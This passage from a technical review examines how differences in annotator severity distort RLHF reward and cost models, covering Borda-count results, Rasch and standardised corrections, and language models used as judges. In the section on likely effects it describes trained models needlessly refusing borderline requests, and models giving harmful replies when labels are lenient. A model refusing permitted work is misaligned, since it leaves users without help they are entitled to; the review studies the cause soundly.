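Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in reward. With a penalty weight of 0.1, their formula multiplies the odds of answering by e^(−3.7), or about 1/40. A language model that initially answered half of the time would end up answering about 2% of the time, even though 41% of the annotators' choices favoured the answer. Training usually stops before this ideal end point, so the actual change would be smaller but in the same direction.

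*Safe RLHF* shows that a badly chosen weight on harm can make training sacrifice helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost, which measures harm, from the reward and tried seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. Multiples of 5 or more improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and multiples of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than adjusting the weight during training. The researchers set these weights themselves, so the experiments do not show how often annotators cause the same imbalance.

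Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of training a reward model on data that mixes two standards. They used Anthropic's early preference data, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot.

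| Training data | Harmful reply scored above safe reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures. It had no record of which standard applied to each comparison, so it had to learn a compromise. The standards came from different instructions, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure differences in annotators' severity.

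### Why more labels do not remove the error

With 100 comparisons of the two wasps' nest responses, the 95% margin of error around −0.37 is about 0.40, so the reward model might still favour the answer by chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 0.04. The extra labels make the estimate of this group's preferences more precise, but no closer to the preferences of a group with a different standard.

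Majority voting increases the imbalance. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, the answer wins 36% of the time instead of 41%. With 25 annotators, it wins about 17% of the time. Voting corrects scattered mistakes well, but here it suppresses the lenient minority's choices.

#### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe in general terms what a reward model learns from people with different standards. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. An annotator's severity counts as hidden context because the model receives the prompt and the responses but not the identity of the person who compared them.

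They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the alternatives. The main step of the proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of P(A preferred to B)

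The left side increases with A's reward, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real projects have limited data, and real reward models must generalise from features of the text, so the rule is better as a guide to the direction of an error than as an exact prediction. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

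To see what the rule means for severity, add a third response that gives only general advice about wasps. It is 1.2 points more helpful than the refusal and 0.3 points riskier. Lenient annotators, with a weight of 1, value the full answer at 1, the cautious answer at 0.9 and the refusal at 0. Severe annotators, with a weight of 3, value them at −1, 0.3 and 0. If 60% of annotators are lenient and everyone always chooses the response she values more, the results are these:

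| Response | Against full answer | Against cautious answer | Against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer the full answer to each alternative, but the cautious answer gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the refusal. In effect, the severe 40% have decided the result. A response can win every head-to-head vote and still not come first, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of Borda-like training.

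A developer may want this result. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and in this example the cautious answer also has the highest average value. They mention the common criticism that the Borda rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The result depends on which responses the project compares. Without the refusal, the full answer would win 60 to 40. It would also win if the project took the majority's choice for each pair, because the ranking would then depend on how many head-to-head votes a response wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many projects reduce labels to majority votes. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore train reward models that favour different responses.

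Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. If every lenient annotator claimed to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's Borda count would fall to 40% and the full answer would rank first. Paid annotators usually have little reason to do this, but such exaggeration would look to a developer like unusual severity towards cautious answers.

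#### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training still ranks responses by their average value across annotators if the differences between annotators behave like independent random errors with the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. Differences in how much weight annotators give to harm don't meet this requirement, because they barely affect judgements of safe responses but strongly affect judgements of risky ones.

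They also prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from pairwise choices alone. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the refusal by one point and 30% prefer the answer by one point, so the refusal leads by 0.4 points on average. If the 30% instead preferred the answer by five points, the answer would lead by 0.8 points on average. If annotators always choose the response they value more, both cases produce the same 70–30 split, and no number of such choices can distinguish them.

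### Severity and random error

Random mistakes shrink an answer's lead but don't reverse it, as long as they flip fewer than half of the labels. Suppose that all annotators have a weight of 1 and prefer the wasps' nest answer 73% of the time, but a faulty interface reverses 20% of the labels at random. The answer then wins about 64% of the comparisons, and its lead falls from 1 to 0.57. A mostly severe group, by contrast, can put the refusal first even if no one makes a careless mistake.

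The labels alone may not show which problem a project has. If half the annotators have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 3, the answer and the refusal each win 50% of the time and get equal rewards. The same would happen if everyone were indifferent or guessing.

Methods for cleaning noisy data can therefore worsen the effects of severity. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher. The researchers treat the most extreme of these pairs as probable mistakes and either reverse their labels or give them less weight.

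Many of the labels that conflicted with the models were probably mistakes. In one pair, the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over a page of sensible advice on how to study for a test. Where the conflict was strongest, GPT-4's choice matched the original label only 16.4% of the time. But in a mostly severe group, the choices of lenient annotators would also conflict with the reward model. If the project reversed those labels, the 41% of choices that favoured the wasps' nest answer would be counted as choices for the refusal.

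Giving each annotator a consistency parameter does not solve this problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this common extension of the standard model. A higher value means that a person's choices follow the shared reward more closely. An annotator who reliably puts safety first in a lenient group will often choose against the shared reward on risky prompts. The model may then give her a low value, as if she were careless, although she applies her own standard consistently.

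### Likely effects on the language model

If most annotators are too severe, the trained model will probably refuse requests needlessly. This happens because the reward model scores a refusal higher than a useful answer with a small risk, or because the cost model classifies that answer as harmful. The effect should be strongest on borderline requests, since even severe annotators rarely flag plainly harmless answers such as recipes.

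A lenient group causes the opposite error. The majority of the DICES crowdworkers flagged only 40% of the conversations that experts considered unsafe. A cost model trained on their flags would give many of the remaining 60% a negative cost, and a language model could then produce similar replies without exceeding its cost limit. This error can be harder for developers to notice, because users complain more readily about refusals than about answers they asked for.

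When severe and lenient annotators balance out, or when the errors are random, good and bad responses get more similar rewards. If all the gaps between rewards shrink by the same proportion, a developer can compensate by reducing the drift penalty. But differences in how much weight annotators give to harm mainly shrink the gaps between risky and safe responses. Suppose annotators agree that a friendly tone is worth 0.3 points but are evenly split on whether the refusal or the answer is better in the wasps' nest example. The two responses then get equal rewards for their content, and the language model learns to give whichever sounds friendlier.

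## What severity does in real datasets and how it is corrected

Researchers can measure severity in real data only if they know who gave each rating and several people rated the same items. The ratings that OpenAI collected to evaluate its 2020 summarisation models only partly meet these conditions, because many of the summaries had only one annotator. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used these ratings to test whether adjusting for severity would change the models' ranking.

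### Ratings of news summaries

Fifteen trained annotators gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, language models of several sizes and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

When two annotators scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Their accuracy scores were identical 68.5% of the time, but they gave so many 7s that they would often have matched by chance.

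T5 had the highest raw average of the language models and was also the largest, with 11 billion parameters. A model trained on news summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback on Reddit posts came third. After the adjustment for severity and centrality, two human-feedback models ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point to one annotator, R10, who scored the larger human-feedback model severely and kept to the middle of the scale.

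Severity probably doesn't explain the whole change. A simpler statistical model with no annotator term had already moved the larger human-feedback model up to second place. Most annotators also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a constant severity would have lowered all 19 together without changing their order. R10 may have been harsher on the larger model's summaries than on others, in which case the adjustment discounted a genuine low opinion of them.

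The adjusted scores may not be comparable either, because the researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries. Suppose Ana has average severity, Ben is one logit more severe and Cara is two logits more severe. Ana and Ben rate system X, Ben and Cara rate system Y, and both systems deserve a score of 2. If each Rasch model sets the average severity of its own annotators to zero, X gets 1.5 and Y gets 0.5. Ben looks severe in the model for X and lenient in the model for Y, and Y still scores lower because its annotators are stricter.

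A single model for all the data would avoid this by giving Ben one severity throughout. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried such a model, with a term for each summary's source, but the data could not support it. They describe their results as a proof of concept. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they could not check whether the adjusted ranking was more accurate than the raw one.

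None of these ratings were used to train a reward model. OpenAI's reward model learned from direct comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, where an annotator's severity cancels out if it is constant. The result is therefore evidence that severity could lead a developer to pick the wrong system, but it is little evidence about what the reward model learned.

### Harm ratings and inconsistent annotators

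Harm ratings are closer to the labels that train a cost model. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 crowdworkers each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, so a difference between two people's averages can't come from the prompts they received.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether annotators' answers reflect stable preferences, using these ratings and those in PRISM, for which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies. Some answers clearly did not. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, but on a few pairs with nearly the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

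Inconsistency differs from severity because an inconsistent annotator's ratings can be too high as often as too low. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. Inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points lower than the other half.

The correlation depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

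inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance of random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across the whole dataset. But Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, so prompts on the same theme could deserve very different ratings. A careful annotator who noticed these differences could get a high ratio, while an annotator who rated every mention of self-harm as harmful would get a low ratio. The second annotator would also tend to give higher ratings, which could produce some of the correlation.

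The ends of the scale could contribute too. The ratio allows for people who use a narrow range, because it compares each annotator with herself, but it does not allow for ratings that pile up at 0 or 100. In this invented example, three annotators agree about six prompts, except that one is 50 points more lenient than the first and another is 50 points more severe:

| Annotator | Self-harm prompts | Privacy prompts | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
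|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Severe | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 80, 100 | 90 | 0.71 |

Running out of room at either end of the scale makes both lenient and severe annotators look less consistent. This would create a negative correlation only if more annotators gave scores close to 0 than close to 100. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to come from the three middle levels of harm, which leaves most annotators room at both ends, so the effect may be small. Repeating the analysis without annotators who often chose 0 or 100 would show how much the effect matters.

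Careless answers are another possible cause. Someone who moves the slider at random averages about 50 and has a ratio near 1. If careful annotators average more than 50, the careless ones will look lenient as well as inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from only the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to combine these two comparisons, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flipped the label on about 11% of prompts.

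A difference in severity alone can cause such flips. If one half of a group rates 13 points higher than the other, many prompts near the cut-off of 50 will change sides, even if both halves are equally reliable. Ordinary data would have fewer flips because fewer items are borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

### Methods of correction

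#### Shared items

Most corrections depend on linkage, so a project has to plan for them before collecting labels. One way to create linkage is to give every annotator the same 100 responses. If 40 annotators each label 2,000 responses, the shared set takes up 5% of their work, and 3,900 labels that could have gone to new responses are repeats.

The shared responses should include many borderline cases, cover all the main topics, and be spread over the whole project, since drift won't show up if everyone labels them on the first day. If annotators can recognise the shared responses, they may judge them more carefully than the rest.

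Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats measure each annotator's consistency, and if all annotators repeat the same items, the project can also use the repeats to estimate severity.

#### Rasch-adjusted scores

With enough shared items, a project can fit the many-facet Rasch model and use its estimates of quality or harm in place of the raw labels. The estimates take account of who gave each label. Suppose two responses each get two flags from three annotators, and the severe and lenient annotators are one logit from average:

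| Who flagged the response | Who passed it | Estimated harm (logits) | Chance that an average annotator flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two severe annotators | An average annotator | 0.06 | 51% |
| Two lenient annotators | An average annotator | 1.40 | 80% |

A majority vote would label both responses harmful. The Rasch model treats the first as a toss-up, because severe annotators flag many borderline responses. But three labels are so little evidence that each estimate has a standard error of about 1.25 logits, almost as large as the difference between the two estimates. When all three annotators flag a response, the basic method gives no finite estimate.

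A project can work around the shortage of labels by estimating each annotator's severity while it trains the cost model, with the average severity set at zero. The developer then discards the severities and uses only the costs. The network predicts a response's cost from its text, so it can combine evidence from similar responses. Teams still need to overlap in the topics they label, because the network cannot separate a team's severity from the danger of a topic that only that team labels.

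Setting the average severity to zero also hides any error the whole group shares. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift the judgements of many annotators together, and that averaging their labels does not remove the shift. The argument is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. To detect a shared error, a project needs an expert key or another outside standard.

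#### Standardised scores

Standardising is the simplest correction for scores:

standardised score = (score − annotator's average) / annotator's standard deviation

Standardising each annotator's scores doesn't require annotators to score any of the same items, but it assumes that they all received responses of similar quality. Suppose Dan's three responses deserve 2, 3 and 4, Eve's deserve 5, 6 and 7, and both annotators score them correctly. Standardising turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. Dan's best response, which deserved a 4, now ranks above Eve's worst, which deserved a 5.

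Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, avoids this by comparing annotators' scores with the predictions of a trained reward model. For each annotator, the method fits a straight line:

annotator's score = slope × predicted reward + offset

The offset mostly reflects severity, and the slope reflects how widely she spreads her scores. Poor responses do not make an annotator look severe, provided that the reward model recognises them as poor. Since a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, the method moves each annotator's estimates towards the group average. The weight on her own estimate is

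weight = variance between annotators / (variance between annotators + squared standard error)

Suppose offsets vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one annotator's scores look 12 points too low. If the estimate of her offset has a standard error of 5 points, its weight is 0.8 and the correction is 9.6 points. If the standard error is 20 points, the weight is 0.2 and the correction is only 2.4 points.

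Raj tested the method on 1,394 annotators from PRISM by predicting scores left out of the fit. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.52 points out of 100. Using a separate line for each annotator reduced it to 23.73, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.33, a total improvement of 8.58%. The improvement on PluriHarms was 9.66%. However, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama-type models trained to predict coherence scores. Severity and habits of scale use explain only a small part of why individual scores are hard to predict, since the PRISM error was still about 23 points after correction.

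#### Filtering and weighting

A project can also remove unusual annotators or give their labels less weight. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest reviewing anyone below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile for severity or centrality. This rule is easy to apply, but it can flag people even in a group whose members hardly differ, and it misses most of the severe annotators in a group that has many.

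Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding inconsistent annotators or multiplying their part of the training loss by a reliability score. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a project would have to measure it directly. In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators would also have made the remaining group more severe, and people using the filter might not notice.

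Filtering by agreement carries a similar risk. In the wasps' nest example with 70% severe annotators, the useful answer won 41% of comparisons. If the project dismissed the lenient minority for disagreeing too often, the answer would win only 27%. A project that had estimated everyone's severity could give the two groups equal total weight, and the answer would win half the time. Choosing those weights means deciding whose standard should count, which the labels don't determine.

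#### Annotator terms in the Bradley-Terry model

For pairwise choices, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that estimate each annotator's reliability along with the shared scores. One version is

P(annotator k prefers A) = σ(α_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

When response A scores one point higher than response B, an annotator whose α is 2 chooses A 88% of the time. An annotator whose α is 0 is guessing, and one whose α is −1 chooses A only 27% of the time, as if she had misread the instructions and were picking the worse response. Reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the project has to assume that most annotators are trustworthy in order to choose between the two versions.

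*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) also uses annotator terms, but to smooth clinicians' labels in a mental-health dataset without losing the differences between them. It pools each annotator's answers across questions so that a few labels on one question do not have too much influence.

A term for constant severity would be useless here, because it cancels in comparisons. Nor does α capture an annotator who puts more weight on harm. She needs a weight of her own:

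P(annotator k prefers A) = σ(difference in helpfulness − w_k × difference in risk)

Estimating w requires separate measures of helpfulness and risk, such as the two rankings in *Safe RLHF*. It also requires many pairs in which the safer response is less helpful, because nearly everyone chooses a response that is better on both measures. The developer still has to decide which weight the reward model should use.

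### Whether correction erases differences in values

An annotator may flag more responses because she takes harm more seriously, and adjusting her labels to the group's average removes that view from the data. Li and colleagues found some support for this objection to correcting severity. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, perhaps because they understood the harm better. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. Personal traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, but these figures understate how much traits matter to severity because most of the variance came from differences between prompts.

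Leaving labels uncorrected does not reliably preserve her view either. Suppose 30% of annotators would flag any response that describes a dangerous hobby, and nobody else would. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each response, the majority flags about 22% of them. The reward model then learns from a mixture of "harmful" and "harmless" labels that matches neither group's standard, because similar responses get different labels depending on which annotators voted.

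The objection is weak in prescriptive work, where the guidelines set the standard. In descriptive work, the correction should remove only the part of an annotator's severity that is constant across items, because the part that varies may reflect knowledge or values that the developer wants to keep. Before applying the correction, a project can check whether an annotator's severity changes with the topic or the group targeted, as Sachdeva and colleagues did for hate speech. Storing the original labels with annotators' anonymous identifiers lets others try a different correction.

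A constant severity can also express a value, so this reply is incomplete. An annotator may sincerely believe that missing a harmful response is always worse than flagging a harmless one. If the project is meant to record opinions, there is no neutral reason to replace her standard with the average of whoever accepted the work. The developer therefore has to say whose standard the reward model should represent.

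Another option is to model annotators individually. In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a profile of each annotator from past labels and gave it to a hate speech classifier along with the text. This helped most with hateful posts where such posts were rare, and with posts on which annotators disagreed. One dataset had only six annotators and the other only 20. A reward model must also score new responses that no annotator has seen, so someone would still have to choose which profiles to use.

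### Language models as judges

A developer can avoid differences between annotators by having one language model label everything. If the model's severity is constant, it cancels out when the model compares responses, as a person's does. But when the model flags responses, its severity affects the whole dataset, because there are no other annotators with different severities to balance it.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the people who labelled the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. All nine were more severe than the median person, meaning they found hate more readily (the paper's scale runs the other way). In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

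The models' severity varied with the question, the order of the questions and the group targeted. Compared with their general level, the models were more severe when judging whether a comment was hate speech, and less severe when judging whether it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less severe. For the model that changed most, a 50% chance of flagging a comment on a yes/no question would fall to about 35%. All nine models were stricter about comments targeting Muslims than their general severity would predict, and most were more lenient about comments targeting gay people.

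Model judges can differ widely in severity when they score essays. In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the most severe and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would have missed the difference.

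Asking a model the same question several times made its scores more stable but no more accurate. Switching to another version of a model changed severity in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points. Updating the judge halfway through a project is therefore like replacing all the annotators at once, and labels from before and after the update may not be comparable.

Models can be corrected in much the same way as people. Sunkavalli calibrated them on essays that already had human scores, and 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that this method could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that wrongly fell below a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. The human scores are an uncertain standard because they came from practice-exam websites that did not record who had marked each essay. This does not affect the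 differences between models.

Calibration cannot correct disagreements about individual items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. With only the three human experts and the larger language models included, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

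They then measured how much the ratings of each summary still differed from the Rasch model's predictions. On this measure, people and language models had trouble with different summaries, and the rank correlation was only 0.09 even between the experts and the larger models. Language models had most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had most trouble judging coherence. All 17 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

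### Reward models trained on corrected labels

No published study appears to have compared reward models trained on severity-corrected and uncorrected versions of the same labels. The closest experiments correct something other than severity or apply the correction at a different stage.

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed human preference labels that conflicted with a model's preferences, about 25% of them in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in OpenAI's summarisation data. It then trained language models on the original and reversed labels with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The percentages are win rates against a model without preference training:

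| Labels | Anthropic's data | Summarisation data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Conflicting labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Reversing labels seems to have helped on Anthropic's data but made little difference to summaries. The experiment does not show whether the gain came from fixing careless mistakes or from overruling annotators who applied a different standard.

Raj's correction addresses severity by adjusting the reward model's scores after training. As long as an annotator's slope is positive, her adjusted scores keep the same order, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with and without individual corrections. Raj also reports a small reinforcement learning test, with one language model and one reward model, in which the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had drifted far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not.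 If a correction applies the same slope and offset to every response, it has the same effect as changing the penalty for drift, so the comparison should include the uncorrected reward with a well-chosen penalty.

A direct test would need labels from annotators of known severity, with different annotators flagging or scoring different responses. Researchers could train two cost models on the same labels, one with severity terms and one without, and then use each to train a language model under the same cost limit. They would compare how often each language model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful replies, rather than accuracy on pairs.
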